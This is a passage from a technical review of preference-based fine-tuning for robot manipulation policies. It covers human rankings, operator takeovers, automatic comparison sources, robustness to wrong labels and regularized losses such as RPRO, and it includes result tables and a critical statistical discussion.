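For each ranking, the person puts three videos of the task in order. RAPL uses these orderings to fine-tune an image encoder, the network that turns a camera image into a list of numbers. It measures the distance $d$ between two videos by matching their encoded frames as cheaply as possible, a technique called optimal transport. If the person ranks video 1 above video 2 and video 2 above video 3, then video 2 should be closer to the best video than video 3 is. Training maximizes the probability of this ordering:

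$$p = \frac{e^{-d(1,2)}}{e^{-d(1,2)}+e^{-d(1,3)}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with distances in place of rewards. A new attempt then gets a high reward if its frames closely match those of a preferred video.

An ordinary reward model has to learn from the rankings both which parts of an image matter and how to turn them into a score, while RAPL only has to learn which parts matter. In one simulated task, an ordinary model trained on 150 rankings focused on the robot arm and the background, while RAPL's encoder focused on the objects and the goal.

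Tian and colleagues tested RAPL on three tasks with a real robot arm. The user wanted the robot to lift a cup by its handle without touching the inside, hold a bag of chips by its edges without crushing the chips, and pick up a fork by the handle and place it gently in a bowl. For each task, they trained a diffusion policy on 100 demonstrations that mixed several ways of doing it. The user ranked 20 sets of the policy's attempts. The researchers then used RAPL's reward to generate 200 synthetic rankings and fine-tuned the policy on those with DPO. The table shows the share of test attempts that the user judged good.

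| Task | Before DPO | 100 human rankings | RAPL, 20 rankings | Ordinary reward model, 20 | Ordinary reward model, 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Fork | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Chips | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Mean | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

RAPL matched DPO trained on 100 human rankings while using a fifth as many human labels. Each task had only 15 test attempts, so the difference between two means has a standard error of about 0.10. RAPL's gain over the starting policy is therefore well beyond chance, but its lead over the ordinary reward model trained on 60 rankings is not. The human rankings clearly contributed, because three encoders trained without them averaged 0.17 to 0.37 with the same frame matching. In each test, the robot sampled 100 motion plans, sorted them into four groups and executed the most likely one. The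 scores therefore measure the policy's most common behaviour and give little information about its rare mistakes.

The number of rankings needed depends on the task. In simulations that used a program instead of a human user and reinforcement learning instead of DPO, the success rate fell from about 70% with 150 rankings to 65% with 100, 58% with 50 and 45% with 25.

Using a learned reward to generate more labels also spreads its mistakes to those labels. If the cup was on the left in most of the preferred videos, the encoder could learn that the left side is good, and this error would affect all 200 synthetic rankings. The frame matching also ignores the order of the frames, so an attempt and the same attempt played backwards would earn nearly the same total reward. Finally, a person can only rank what the policy already does, but this was not a problem here because the starting policies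 behaved as the user wanted in 20% to 40% of attempts.

*PreferenceFlow* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also trains a scoring model on a small amount of human feedback, but this feedback comes from people who step in while the robot is working.

### Taking over from the robot

An operator who takes control shows the policy both where it went wrong and what it should have done. In FlowPRO, Wu and colleagues have an operator watch the policy and stop it when it makes an error or a dangerous movement. The robot then rewinds to a pose the operator chooses from just before the error began. The movement from that pose to the stop becomes the rejected trajectory. The operator puts the objects back to match the earlier camera image and steers the robot through the correct movement with hand controllers, which produces the preferred trajectory.

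One intervention yields a pair with the same starting state. The operator decides how far back to go, so the rejected half contains little besides the fault. (HAPO, by Xia and colleagues, instead marks a fixed number of actions before every takeover as undesirable.) *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026) uses the same collection procedure with another base policy.

Wu and colleagues collected between 30 and 89 pairs per task in the first of three rounds. Over all three rounds, they collected 90 pairs for inserting a USB plug, 100 for packing cosmetics, 136 for packing a pencil case and 161 for putting a cap on a pen. The base policies had learned from between 298 and 773 demonstrations per task, so the corrections were a modest addition. In a survey of the operators who collected the data, about 80% or more agreed that the system was effortless, easy to learn and quick to respond, but only 56% agreed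 that resetting between trials took little extra effort.

A method can avoid the reset by computing afterward what the policy would have done. In PreferenceFlow, the operator takes over, and the frozen policy later generates its own action chunk from each state the operator passed through. The operator's next ten actions, a third of a second of movement, count as preferred to the policy's ten. Tang and colleagues recorded 50 episodes with interventions per task, each with 2 to 5 seconds of human control in total. Since a new window starts at every step, this yields a few thousand overlapping pairs. The pairs train a scoring model that adjusts the policy's actions as the policy generates them, while the policy's weights stay fixed. On four connector-plugging tasks, this raised average success from 69% to 90.5%, while fine-tuning the policy to imitate the interventions reached 84.5%. With 200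 trials per method, the 6-point advantage over fine-tuning is suggestive but could be chance.

Both actions in each pair start from exactly the same state, which a scene restored by hand can't guarantee. But the robot never executes the rejected actions, so nobody knows whether they would have failed. An operator who takes over because of a bad approach may keep control for another two seconds, and the method labels all the policy's proposals during that time as worse, even if they were good.

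*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* reduces this problem by showing the operator the policy's planned motion. A headset draws the next 30 actions (1.5 seconds of motion) as coloured paths in the workspace and updates them every half second, including while the operator is in control. The operator takes over when the path looks wrong and returns control when it looks right. The last path displayed before the operator returns control counts as accepted, so it never becomes a rejected example. Earlier paths that the operator would also have accepted can still be mislabelled.

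The preview also addresses a bias caused by late corrections. An operator who waits until the gripper has missed the eggplant must first back away and approach again. If many corrections begin with this recovery movement, the policy may learn to back away when nothing is wrong. In successful attempts, policies trained on early corrections, made before the error, had about a tenth as many unnecessary recovery movements as policies trained on late ones. With five correction episodes per condition, average success was 70.3% for a diffusion policy and 76.9% for a pretrained VLA, compared with 44.0% and 57.8% under HG-DAgger, which imitates the corrections of an operator who decides when to take over. These gains combine the effects of earlier corrections and a preference loss.

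All three takeover methods have another bias, because the preferred actions come from a person and the rejected ones from the policy. People who steer a robot with a hand controller move at their own speed and with small hesitations. Training could teach the model to separate preferred from rejected actions partly by these habits rather than by the correction. Tang and colleagues try to prevent this by scoring each action in a chunk separately, so that the score doesn't depend on the style of the whole movement.

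### From one correction to a pair at every state

The two trajectories in a rewound pair share only their first state, so each later camera image has either a preferred or a rejected action chunk, but not both. Wu and colleagues fill in the missing chunk, using a different rule for each of three kinds of state.

For a state $M$ on the rejected trajectory, the policy's next 50 actions serve as the rejected chunk. The preferred chunk has to be invented. A program first looks for the point $M'$ on the preferred trajectory where the gripper's pose was most similar, using the distance

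$$d(M,M') = \lVert p_M-p_{M'}\rVert + 0.5\,\theta(M,M') + 0.2\,\lvert g_M-g_{M'}\rvert$$

where $p$ is the gripper's position, $\theta$ the angle between the two orientations and $g$ how far the gripper is open, from 0 to 1. If positions are in metres, an open gripper and a closed one are as far apart as two positions 20 cm from each other. The program therefore rarely matches a state before a grasp to one after it.

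The 50 actions that followed $M'$ in the operator's recording become the target. The synthetic chunk spends its first 35 steps moving from $M$ to $J$, the point the operator reached 35 steps into the target, and then copies the target's last 15 steps. The first 35 steps follow a smooth cubic Bézier curve that arrives at $J$ in the operator's direction of travel. The program ignores the arm's direction at $M$ because it was probably wrong.

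States on the preferred trajectory have no recorded mistake to compare with, so FlowPRO uses the operator's actions as both the preferred and the rejected chunk. The two cancel in the comparison, and only the imitation term and the regularizer in the loss affect the policy. FlowPRO treats states from the original demonstrations the same way.

Although every state formally has a pair, real comparisons exist only along the failed path. If the operator rewinds by three seconds, the rejected trajectory contains 150 states. The program excludes the last second, for reasons explained below, which leaves about 100 comparisons from one correction. Neighbouring comparisons are nearly identical, however.

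### Is the synthetic path physically possible?

Nobody has executed the bridge from $M$ to $J$, and the program doesn't check it against a map of obstacles. Wu and colleagues discuss the danger that a synthetic path could pass through the wall of a USB socket, and offer three reasons why it shouldn't matter.

They argue that the bridge is too short to reach an obstacle. It covers 70% of a chunk, which they describe as a fraction of a second and typically a few millimetres to a centimetre of movement. But their hardware runs 50-step chunks at 50 steps per second, so a chunk lasts one second and the bridge 0.7 seconds. An arm moving at 10 cm per second would cover 7 cm in that time. A centimetre is plausible during slow, careful insertion, but even a few millimetres can be too much there because the plug has almost no clearance.

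The program also never starts a bridge in the last second of the rejected trajectory. The operator stops the robot when a collision is imminent, so any collision should occur within that second. This precaution is sensible, but it depends on how quickly the operator reacts. If the operator takes two seconds to notice that the plug has caught on the rim, one second of contact remains in the data.

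Finally, Wu and colleagues argue that the trained policy never reaches the dangerous states because corrections at earlier states have already steered it back. As evidence, they report seeing no failures caused by the interpolation in any round or task. But the argument holds only if the training has worked, and a policy that is in its first round or starts slightly off course may still reach those states. They also didn't test the interpolation separately. Their trajectory-wise baseline omits it but also changes the unit of comparison.

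These safeguards concern the gripper's path, but a synthetic correction can also be wrong because an object has moved. Suppose the robot bumps the eggplant early in the rejected stretch and pushes it 3 cm to the side. The operator rewinds, puts the eggplant back and demonstrates a good grasp. For a state after the bump, the camera image shows the eggplant in its new place, but the synthetic chunk leads to the old one. The program can't detect this because its distance compares only gripper poses, so the loss trains the policy to reach for a spot where there is no eggplant. An imprecise reset causes a smaller error of the same kind, which could matter when packing the cosmetics because that task needs sub-centimetre accuracy.

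The bridge can also require an abrupt change of speed, because it always starts straight towards $J$ at 1.5 times its average straight-line speed, even if the arm was moving the other way. A real arm needs time to turn around, so a synthetic corrective path is not always physically valid. The method depends on keeping invalid paths rare. Wu and colleagues report success rates of 92% to 99% for the final policies, which suggests that this worked on their four tasks.

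### When labels are wrong

People also make mistakes, and the Bradley-Terry model covers only some of them. It accounts for a judge confusing two attempts that are about equally good, but not for a tired judge pressing the wrong button when one attempt is clearly better. Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026), in *RoDiF*, call the second kind of mistake a corrupted label. They assume that at most a fraction $\gamma$ of the labels is corrupted, but make no assumption about which ones.

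Vatsa and colleagues treat each label as a test, which a policy passes if its implicit reward is higher for the preferred behaviour. With clean labels, the policy that the person wants passes every test, so any policy that fails a test can be discarded. Under that rule, however, a single wrong label eliminates the right policy. They therefore count the passes as votes and keep every policy that passes at least a share $1-\gamma$ of the tests. With three labels, one of them wrong, a policy needs only two votes to be kept.

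Training needs a smooth version of this rule. For $M$ pairs of trajectories with $T$ steps each, let $m_{i,t}$ be the scaled margin between the preferred and rejected actions at step $t$ of pair $i$. With the settings used in the experiments, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RoDiF}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sigma(m_{i,t})-\nu(1-\gamma)MT\Big)$$

where $\nu$ is a constant close to 1. Each $\sigma(m_{i,t})$ is a soft vote between 0 and 1. Suppose there are 100 votes and $\gamma$ is 0.3, so the target is about 70. Every vote starts at 0.5, for a total of 50, and training raises the total. Once it passes 70, the loss gives little reason to satisfy the remaining comparisons, which may be the wrong ones.

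Like KTO, RoDiF gives little weight to a comparison whose label strongly conflicts with the policy. This protects the policy from wrong labels, but it also slows learning when such a label is correct.

The method guarantees only that the right policy is among those with enough votes. Other policies may also have enough, and nothing ensures that training finds the right one.

RoDiF computes the margins from a diffusion policy by adding up the log-ratios of all the steps in the denoising chain, rather than using the denoising error as a substitute for the log-probability. It also compares step $t$ of one attempt with step $t$ of the other, although the robot may be in quite different situations by then.

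Vatsa and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks that the robot can complete in more than one way. For each task, they chose one way as preferred, such as passing obstacles on the left or sorting the red block before the blue one. They collected 20 to 50 attempts of the preferred kind per task and 20 to 65 of the other, paired every preferred attempt with every attempt of the other kind without any human labelling, and reversed a random share of the labels. In the table, the first number in each cell is the success rate and the second is the share of attempts that follow the preferred way, both in percent.

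| Task | Before training | No wrong labels | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid obstacles | 78 / 20 | 88 / 88 | 86 / 86 | 84 / 84 |
| Push blocks | 58 / 20 | 53 / 68 | 56 / 75 | 54 / 66 |
| Sort blocks | 82 / 23 | 84 / 38 | 79 / 34 | 84 / 33 |
| Align a box | 5 / 82 | 12 / 90 | 8 / 89 | 8 / 86 |
| Stack blocks | 23 / 26 | 29 / 52 | 25 / 43 | 27 / 41 |

With 30% of the labels wrong, the preferred way of doing the obstacle task still gained 64 percentage points, versus 68 with clean labels. On the stacking task, it gained 15 points instead of 26, but an evaluation on that task had only 20 attempts. The success rate changed little, and on the pushing task it was slightly lower than before training in all three conditions.

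Vatsa and colleagues also compared RoDiF with three variants of DPO from language-model research. CPO adds an imitation term, IPO is designed to reduce overfitting, and SimPO requires a minimum margin. The results appear to come from the obstacle task, since RoDiF's numbers match those in the first row above. Each cell again gives the success rate, then the share done the preferred way.

| Method | No wrong labels | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
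|---|---|---|---|
| RoDiF | 88 / 88 | 86 / 86 | 84 / 84 |
| CPO | 76 / 69 | 77 / 70 | 78 / 71 |
| IPO | 65 / 63 | 49 / 47 | 69 / 58 |
| SimPO | 43 / 43 | 10 / 9 | 27 / 21 |

RoDiF scores highest throughout, but this is weak evidence that it is robust to wrong labels. Even when every label is correct, its success rate is 12 to 45 points above those of the three baselines, all of which do worse than the untrained policy's 78%. CPO doesn't decline as the share of wrong labels grows. IPO and SimPO do better with 30% wrong labels than with 20%, which suggests that their results vary a lot for other reasons. Ordinary DPO on the same diffusion chains is a fairer comparison. According to Vatsa and colleagues, it did about as well as RoDiF with correct labels but fell behind as the share of wrong labels grew.

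For two of the tasks, obstacles and pushing, they set $\gamma$ according to the true share of wrong labels, which a developer wouldn't know. For the other three they used 0.45 throughout, a more realistic test. In a separate trial with 20% wrong labels, the method worked best with $\gamma$ at or slightly above the true share and badly at 0.8. No setting of $\gamma$ helps when more than half the labels are wrong, and in those trials the policy learned the opposite preference.

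Random reversals are also easy errors to handle. On the obstacle task, each preferred attempt appears in 20 pairs. Even if 30% of all labels are wrong, fewer than 2% of these attempts lose more than half of their comparisons. In theory, ordinary DPO can tolerate such errors too. If it can't memorize individual pairs, its best margin with 30% random reversals is about 0.85, which is small but still has the right sign.

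Human mistakes tend to cluster. If a person sorting recordings into good and bad misjudges one, all of its roughly 20 pairs are wrong, and the majority then supports the mistake. Takeovers produce clusters too, for example when an operator keeps control too long and every acceptable proposal in that stretch counts as rejected. Vatsa and colleagues' experiments don't include errors of this kind.

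## How can comparisons be produced without people?

A program can compare thousands of attempts, but because it applies the same rule to all of them, its errors can cluster even more than a person's. Some rules need a simulator or another way to detect success, while others need little more than the demonstrations already used to train the policy.

### Scoring attempts with generated code

Zhang and colleagues rank the policy's attempts with a procedure they call guided-cost preference generation. It uses several pretrained models to turn an instruction into measures that a program can compute from a recording of an attempt.

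The first is a vision-language model called Hamster, which receives the instruction and an image of the starting scene. It divides the task into stages, such as grasping the eggplant, moving it to the pot and dropping it in, and marks points in the image that a program uses to cut each recording into stages. Image-segmentation models track keypoints in the recorded images, such as the centres of the eggplant and the pot. Finally, GPT-4o writes a cost function for each stage. Its prompt contains the instruction, the image, a worked example and a request for Python functions that take the positions of the gripper and the keypoints and return a lower number for better behaviour.

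Zhang and colleagues print the code that computes costs for the task of putting a grape into a black bowl. For task completion, the cost of grasping is the distance from the gripper to the grape, and the cost of the later stages is the distance from the gripper to the bowl. The safety version adds a cost when the gripper doesn't approach from above or comes within 0.1 units of an obstacle. The efficiency version counts how many small steps the remaining distance would take. A developer can change what counts as good behaviour by editing these costs, without collecting new labels. Each cost also has a threshold, and lowering it makes the ranking stricter about that cost.

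The generated code doesn't always measure what it should. According to its comment, the function for the last stage makes sure the grape rests in the bowl, but it computes the distance from the gripper to the bowl, so an empty gripper at the centre of the bowl would have a cost of zero.

If $C_i$ is the cost of stage $i$ and there are $S$ stages, the external score of an attempt is

$$R_{\text{ext}}(\zeta)=\prod_{i=1}^{S}e^{-C_i}=e^{-(C_1+\dots+C_S)}$$

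Zhang and colleagues chose a product over a sum because an attempt that goes badly early is unlikely to go well later. But the product depends only on the total cost, as the right-hand side shows, so a bad first stage counts no more than a bad last one. The exponential keeps the score between 0 and 1 as long as no cost is negative, so a single huge cost can't outweigh everything else.

The final score adds the policy's own log-likelihood for the attempt and a success flag $I$, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

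$$R(\zeta)=0.01\,\log\pi(\zeta)+0.01\,R_{\text{ext}}(\zeta)+2\,I(\zeta)$$

Suppose the eggplant task has two stages, grasping and placing, and one attempt has a grasping cost of 0.2 and a placing cost of 0.5. Its external score is $e^{-0.7}$, or about 0.50. If the attempt succeeded and its log-likelihood is −150, the total is $-1.5+0.005+2=0.505$. The table compares this attempt with two others. All the costs and log-likelihoods are invented.

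| Attempt | Grasping cost | Placing cost | External score | Log-likelihood | Success | Total | Total without the flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.50 | −150 | 1 | 0.505 | −1.495 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.74 | −155 | 1 | 0.457 | −1.543 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.25 | −140 | 0 | −1.398 | −1.398 |

The program would pair A, the highest-ranked attempt, with C, the lowest-ranked. B had the lowest costs but ranks below A because the policy was slightly less likely to produce it. Without the success flag, the program would label C, a failed attempt, as preferred and B, the cleanest success, as rejected.

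### Which parts of the score matter?

Zhang and colleagues tested the parts by removing them one at a time, and also tried pairing a random success with a random failure. The table shows average success in SimplerEnv after one round of training. The average before that round was 29.5%.

| How pairs were chosen | Success (%) | Gain over SFT (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Full score | 43.11 | 13.6 |
| Without self-likelihood | 38.56 | 9.0 |
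| Without external costs | 36.83 | 7.3 |
| Random success and failure | 34.63 | 5.1 |
| Without the success flag | 34.36 | 4.8 |

Removing the success flag did the most harm. The flag is the same signal that task-reward reinforcement learning maximizes. In a simulator, a program can compute it from the objects' positions. On a real arm, a person or a trained detector has to supply it, so the procedure is not fully automatic. The flag alone isn't enough, since randomly pairing successes with failures also uses it and gained only 5.1 points.

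The contribution of the external costs is harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues say that they chose the weights so that the three terms contribute comparably. But with a weight of 0.01 and costs that are never negative, the external term can't exceed 0.01, while success is worth 2. The external term can change the order of two attempts with the same outcome only if their log-likelihoods differ by less than 1. An OpenVLA attempt in simulation contains about 500 tokens, so most differences are probably much larger. Removing the external costs should then leave most pairs unchanged, yet the success rate fell by 6.3 points.

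Either the code scales the terms differently from the paper, or training varies by several points from run to run. The second is plausible because one round in SimplerEnv yields only 16 pairs. The test trials also add some noise. If each of the 19 test tasks had 50 trials, as the rounding suggests, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The 8.5-point advantage over random pairs is about 3.5 standard errors, and the 4.6-point effect of self-likelihood is just under two.

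Self-likelihood favours what the policy already does. In the first round, the policy is the same as the reference policy, so attempts that are more likely under the reference score higher. If the score were the true reward, the optimal policy would contain the factor $\pi_{\text{ref}}(\zeta)^{1+0.01/\beta}$, which sharpens the reference. With $\beta=0.1$, the exponent would be 1.1, so an attempt that was 148 times as likely as another would become 245 times as likely. TPO uses only the order of the attempts, not the size of the difference in their scores, so the actual sharpening may be stronger.

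Favoring the attempts the policy was most likely to produce can be useful when several succeed, because a typical success is easier to repeat than one that depended on an odd movement. It is less useful among failures, because the lowest-scoring attempt becomes the rejected one, and that tends to be the failure the policy was least likely to produce. If the policy usually fails by closing the gripper too early, that mistake ranks above rarer ones, and training may not correct it.

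The log-likelihood also drops with every additional action, so shorter attempts score higher on this term. At −0.3 per token, a success would have to last about 95 actions longer than a failure to rank below it. Failures often run until the time limit, so this bias usually ranks them below successes, as the success flag does.

### Pairs from demonstrations alone

*Enhancing Visual Conditioning via Track-Following Preference Optimization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Chen, Jian and colleagues, 2026) produces comparisons without new attempts or a success check. Its method, VISTA, addresses a weakness of VLAs, which sometimes predict actions that barely depend on the camera image.

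To measure this dependence, they add heavy noise to the image and compute the KL divergence between the policy's predictions with and without the noise. A value near zero means the image makes little difference. They tested a version of OpenVLA that predicts eight actions (56 tokens) at once, in 100 attempts at LIBERO's Spatial tasks. The predictions depended more on the image in successful attempts than in failed ones, especially for the first few tokens. This is only a correlation. The policy may have relied less on the image in failed attempts because it had already drifted into an unfamiliar situation.

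VISTA builds its preference pairs from the demonstrations. A point-tracking model follows 900 points through the next frames of a recording, and a program discards those that hardly move. It draws the paths of 16 of the remaining points onto the current image to show how the arm and the objects are about to move. The prompt asks for the eight actions that follow these paths. The preferred answer is the demonstrated actions, and the rejected answer is the action chunk for another image in the same training batch.

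The choice of rejected actions determines what the loss rewards. The preferred chunk comes from the distribution $p(A\mid O)$ of demonstrated actions for image $O$, and the rejected chunk comes from $p(A)$, the distribution over all images. For pairs drawn in this way, the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly with the reward

$$r(O,A)=\log\frac{p(A\mid O)}{p(A)}$$

plus any term that depends only on $O$. An action has a high reward if it is more common with this image than in the dataset as a whole, so the loss directly strengthens the link between image and action.

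The reward does not measure whether an action is good. If two chunks suit an image equally well but one is ten times as common in the dataset, the rarer one gets a reward 2.3 higher. Training to the optimum would therefore bias the policy against common movements even where they are correct. Two images in a batch can also require nearly the same movement, which makes the label almost arbitrary. The rejected chunks are real robot movements, unlike the noise-perturbed actions in Xia and colleagues' DPO baseline, but they aren't mistakes the policy makes.

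The robot's camera images have no tracks drawn on them during operation, so VISTA needs a further stage. It freezes the track-trained policy and trains a copy on plain images. The copy imitates the demonstrations and learns to match the internal features that the frozen policy computes from the same images with tracks. This return to imitation probably also corrects much of the bias against common actions.

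On LIBERO, VISTA raised OpenVLA's average success rate from 76.3% to 79.4%, with gains of 1.8 to 5.2 percentage points in the four task groups. With 500 attempts per group, the average gain of 3.1 points is about 2.4 standard errors. In these tests, the robot carried out four of the eight predicted actions before predicting again. When it carried out all eight, VISTA raised the average from 70.5% to 73.5% but lowered success on the Long tasks from 52.8% to 49.4%.

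CALVIN is another simulated benchmark, in which the robot has to complete chains of five tasks in a scene it hasn't seen in training. The token-based OpenVLA went from 3.31 completed tasks per chain to 3.34, a difference well within chance. The version with continuous outputs went from 3.87 to 4.02, a difference of about two standard errors with the 1,000 chains in the test.

Chen and colleagues also compared training recipes on the Spatial tasks. VISTA did best, followed by the same method without feature matching. A policy that imitated the plain and track-annotated data together in a single stage did worst, which suggests that imitating the tracks is not enough. They did not test a variant that matched its features to those of a policy trained by imitation to follow tracks, which would show how much of the gain comes from the preference loss and how much from feature matching.

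### Comparing predicted outcomes and expert actions

Hung, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *NORA-1.5*, sample several action chunks from the policy for each training image and rank them without moving a robot, whereas VISTA's rejected actions don't come from the policy. NORA-1.5 is a VLA of about 3 billion parameters that can output actions through flow matching or as tokens.

One of their two rankings uses a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after an action. Given the current image $o_t$ and a chunk $a$ of five actions, it predicts the embedding of the resulting image, meaning the output of an image encoder. The reward is higher the closer this prediction $W(o_t,a)$ is to the embedding $J(o_g)$ of a goal image. The other ranking compares the chunk with the expert's recorded actions $a^*$:

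$$R_g=-\lVert J(o_g)-W(o_t,a)\rVert_1,\qquad R_a=-\lVert a^*-a\rVert_1$$

The goal image can be either the last frame of the demonstration or a subgoal, which is the frame recorded five steps later. A combined score is $R_g+0.5\,R_a$. Because every candidate responds to the same image, the normalizing terms in DPO cancel exactly.

Suppose the expert moved the eggplant around the tap on the left, and the policy proposes a route on the right that works just as well. That route is rejected under the expert distance, and probably under the subgoal reward too, since after five actions the arm is on the wrong side of the tap. Only the final-goal reward does not depend on the route. But five actions bring the scene only slightly closer to the final image, so small prediction errors can decide the ranking.

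The table shows success rates in percent. The first SimplerEnv column gives results with backgrounds taken from real photographs, and the second gives results with varied lighting, textures and surrounding objects. The real arm attempted each of 13 tasks ten times, using the token version of the policy.

| Ranking used for DPO | SimplerEnv, real backgrounds | SimplerEnv, varied scenes | LIBERO | Real arm |
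|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 77.9 | 70.7 | 94.5 | 56.9 |
| Final goal | 76.4 | 72.5 | 95.0 | – |
| Subgoal | 78.7 | 72.2 | – | – |
| Expert distance | 81.2 | 72.5 | 94.9 | 57.7 |
| Final goal + expert distance | 82.8 | 71.9 | 94.8 | 61.5 |
| Subgoal + expert distance | 79.0 | 73.0 | – | 70.0 |

The 13-point gain on the real arm is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in the test trials. Most of it came from tasks with unfamiliar objects or instructions. In simulation, the differences are smaller and the ranking changes from one column to the next. Hung and colleagues' main results use the final goal with expert distance for SimplerEnv and the final goal alone for LIBERO, while their best result on the real arm used subgoals. Each was the best or nearly the best in its test, but a developer with a new robot wouldn't know in advance which one to choose.

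In a SimplerEnv task of moving one object near another, with real backgrounds, the final-goal reward lowered success from 78.7% to 73.9%. Hung and colleagues suggest that this reward does not account for obstacles the robot has to avoid on the way. The subgoal reward raised success to 81.8%, possibly because each subgoal comes from a demonstration that avoided the obstacles.

They also argue that expert distance harms the policy in the real world by forcing it onto a single route, but the evidence is weak. In the seven real tasks of putting an unfamiliar object on a plate with other objects nearby, expert distance did worse than SFT in three, better in one and the same in three. It brought almost no benefit on the real arm, but the trials don't establish that it made the policy worse.

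All these rankings use images from demonstrations, so the pairs never cover what the policy should do after it makes a mistake.

### Longer predictions and machine judges

A world model that generates video can simulate more than five actions. *EmbodiedWorld-200K* (2026) uses one to train an agent for the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The real game is used only to supply starting images and help produce candidate action sequences. The world model generates video of what happens next, and a model that answers questions about images scores the results. These scores determine the preference pairs for DPO. The agent first has to learn the basics by imitation, because an untrained agent's rollouts would be too noisy to compare. Errors in the generated video could teach the agent to prefer actions that work only in the world model.

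For cars, *VL-DPO* (2026) compares machine and human labels. A vision-language model produced up to 11 comparisons per traffic scene, while the human data contained only three. Combined with imitation, the machine comparisons scored 8.16 on a measure of agreement with human preferences, and the human comparisons scored 8.01. The average position error was slightly worse with the machine comparisons, at 2.88 instead of 2.67. Without imitation, their preference score was only 7.44. The machine comparisons may have scored higher than the human ones because there were more of them, so the result doesn't show that a single machine comparison is as good as a human one.

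Developers can also write requirements in temporal logic, which can state what must always happen, never happen, or happen in a certain order. A program can then check each recording against these requirements. The table below compares the other automatic sources.

| Source of the comparison | What it measures | What it needs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success flag | Whether the attempt reached the goal | Simulator state, a success detector or a person | Ranks a lucky or dangerous success above a careful near miss |
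| Generated stage costs | Distances between the gripper and keypoints | Vision-language models and accurate positions of objects | The code may track the gripper when the object is what matters |
| Self-likelihood | How typical the attempt is of the policy | The policy's action probabilities | Favours habits, including bad ones, and short attempts |
| Visual tracks with swapped actions | Whether actions fit the motion drawn on the image | Demonstrations and a point tracker | Rejected actions are not real failures, and some would have been correct |
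| Distance to expert actions | How closely the policy copies the demonstration | Demonstrations with recorded actions | Rejects other routes that work equally well |
| World-model distance to a goal | How close the predicted result is to a goal image | A world model that suits the robot, and goal images | Prediction errors can decide the ranking, and a final goal ignores obstacles |
| Vision-language judge | Whether the result looks right | A capable model and images of real or predicted results | Misses what images don't show, such as a weak grip |

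## Why can preference training destroy skills the robot already had?

Preference training can make a policy worse through over-optimization or forgetting. In over-optimization, the loss keeps falling while the policy gets worse at the task in the comparisons. For example, after training on pairs of good and bad eggplant grasps, the arm might make a motion that resembles neither. In forgetting, the policy loses skills that the comparisons didn't cover. It might get better at grasping eggplants but become unable to open a drawer, because none of the comparisons involved drawers. A loss that prevents over-optimization may not reduce forgetting.

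### Equal losses, different policies

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two implicit rewards. Suppose training gives the good grasp an implicit reward of 5 and the bad one −5. The difference is 10 and the loss is about 0.00005. If the rewards are −100 and −110 instead, the difference is still 10, so the loss and the gradient weight are the same, but the policy has become much less likely to produce the good grasp than it was before training. Wu and colleagues call this problem likelihood underdetermination, a term from PRO (proximalized preference optimization), a method for language models.

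These numbers are realistic. When Wu and colleagues trained a flow-matching policy with plain DPO, the implicit reward of the preferred actions fell to around −100 but stayed higher than that of the rejected actions. With their setting of $\beta=3.5$, a reward of −100 means the flow-matching error rose by about 57. Shan and colleagues saw the same pattern in small diffusion policies, which ranked more pairs correctly while getting worse at denoising both the preferred and the rejected actions.

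The rewards tend to fall because the error can't drop below zero, so a large lead has to come mostly from lowering the rejected action's reward. The two actions are also similar. In FlowPRO, both action chunks start from the same gripper pose, so an update that makes the network worse at reconstructing one probably makes it worse at reconstructing the other. The loss still falls as long as the rejected chunk's error rises more.

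This risk is greater with continuous actions. A flow-matching policy can output numbers outside normal limits, while a token-based policy can only choose among its bins, which keep each number within those limits even when the movement is wrong. For Wu and colleagues' two-armed robot, an action chunk has 1,000 continuous numbers, ten per arm at each of 50 steps. A preference pair describes two points in this space, and the policy can move away from both in countless directions.

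The original PRO loss has a term for the total probability of all answers outside the pair. Wu and colleagues prove that this term is always zero for continuous actions, because two single points have no probability mass and all other actions therefore have a total probability of 1 under any policy. They drop the term, so nothing in the comparison depends on which other actions the policy shifts probability to. The flow-matching error doesn't prevent this drift, because it can rise for every action at once. A robot then physically carries out the faulty movements, whereas a language model with the same problem would only write nonsense.

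### A loss that holds the rewards near zero

Wu and colleagues address the problem with a loss called RPRO (robotic flow-matching proximalized preference optimization). If $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected chunks and $\ell_\theta$ is the flow-matching error, the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPRO}}=\tfrac{1}{3}\Big[-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)+\Omega(r_w)+\Omega(r_l)\Big]+\ell_\theta(O,A_w)$$

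$$\Omega(r)=-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(r)+\log\sigma(-r)\big]$$

The first term in the brackets is the ordinary DPO loss. $\Omega$ is the proximal regularizer, which is smallest when a reward is zero and grows as the reward moves away from zero in either direction. The last term is an ordinary imitation loss on the preferred chunk. The weights of 1/3 and 1 were the same for all four tasks.

For large rewards, $\Omega$ is about half the reward's absolute value, so it clearly separates the two cases that DPO can't distinguish.

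| | Before training | Rewards 5 and −5 | Rewards −100 and −110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO term | 0.69 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| Regularizer, both actions | 1.39 | 5.01 | 105.00 |

The regularizer also discourages moderate rewards: even 5 and −5 give a higher total loss than the untrained policy. Apart from the imitation term, the loss is lowest when the rewards are about 0.76 and −0.76, an implied preference of 82%, whereas plain DPO would push a consistently labelled pair toward 100%. RPRO therefore limits how strongly the policy can respond to a comparison, even when the rejected behaviour was an obvious mistake.

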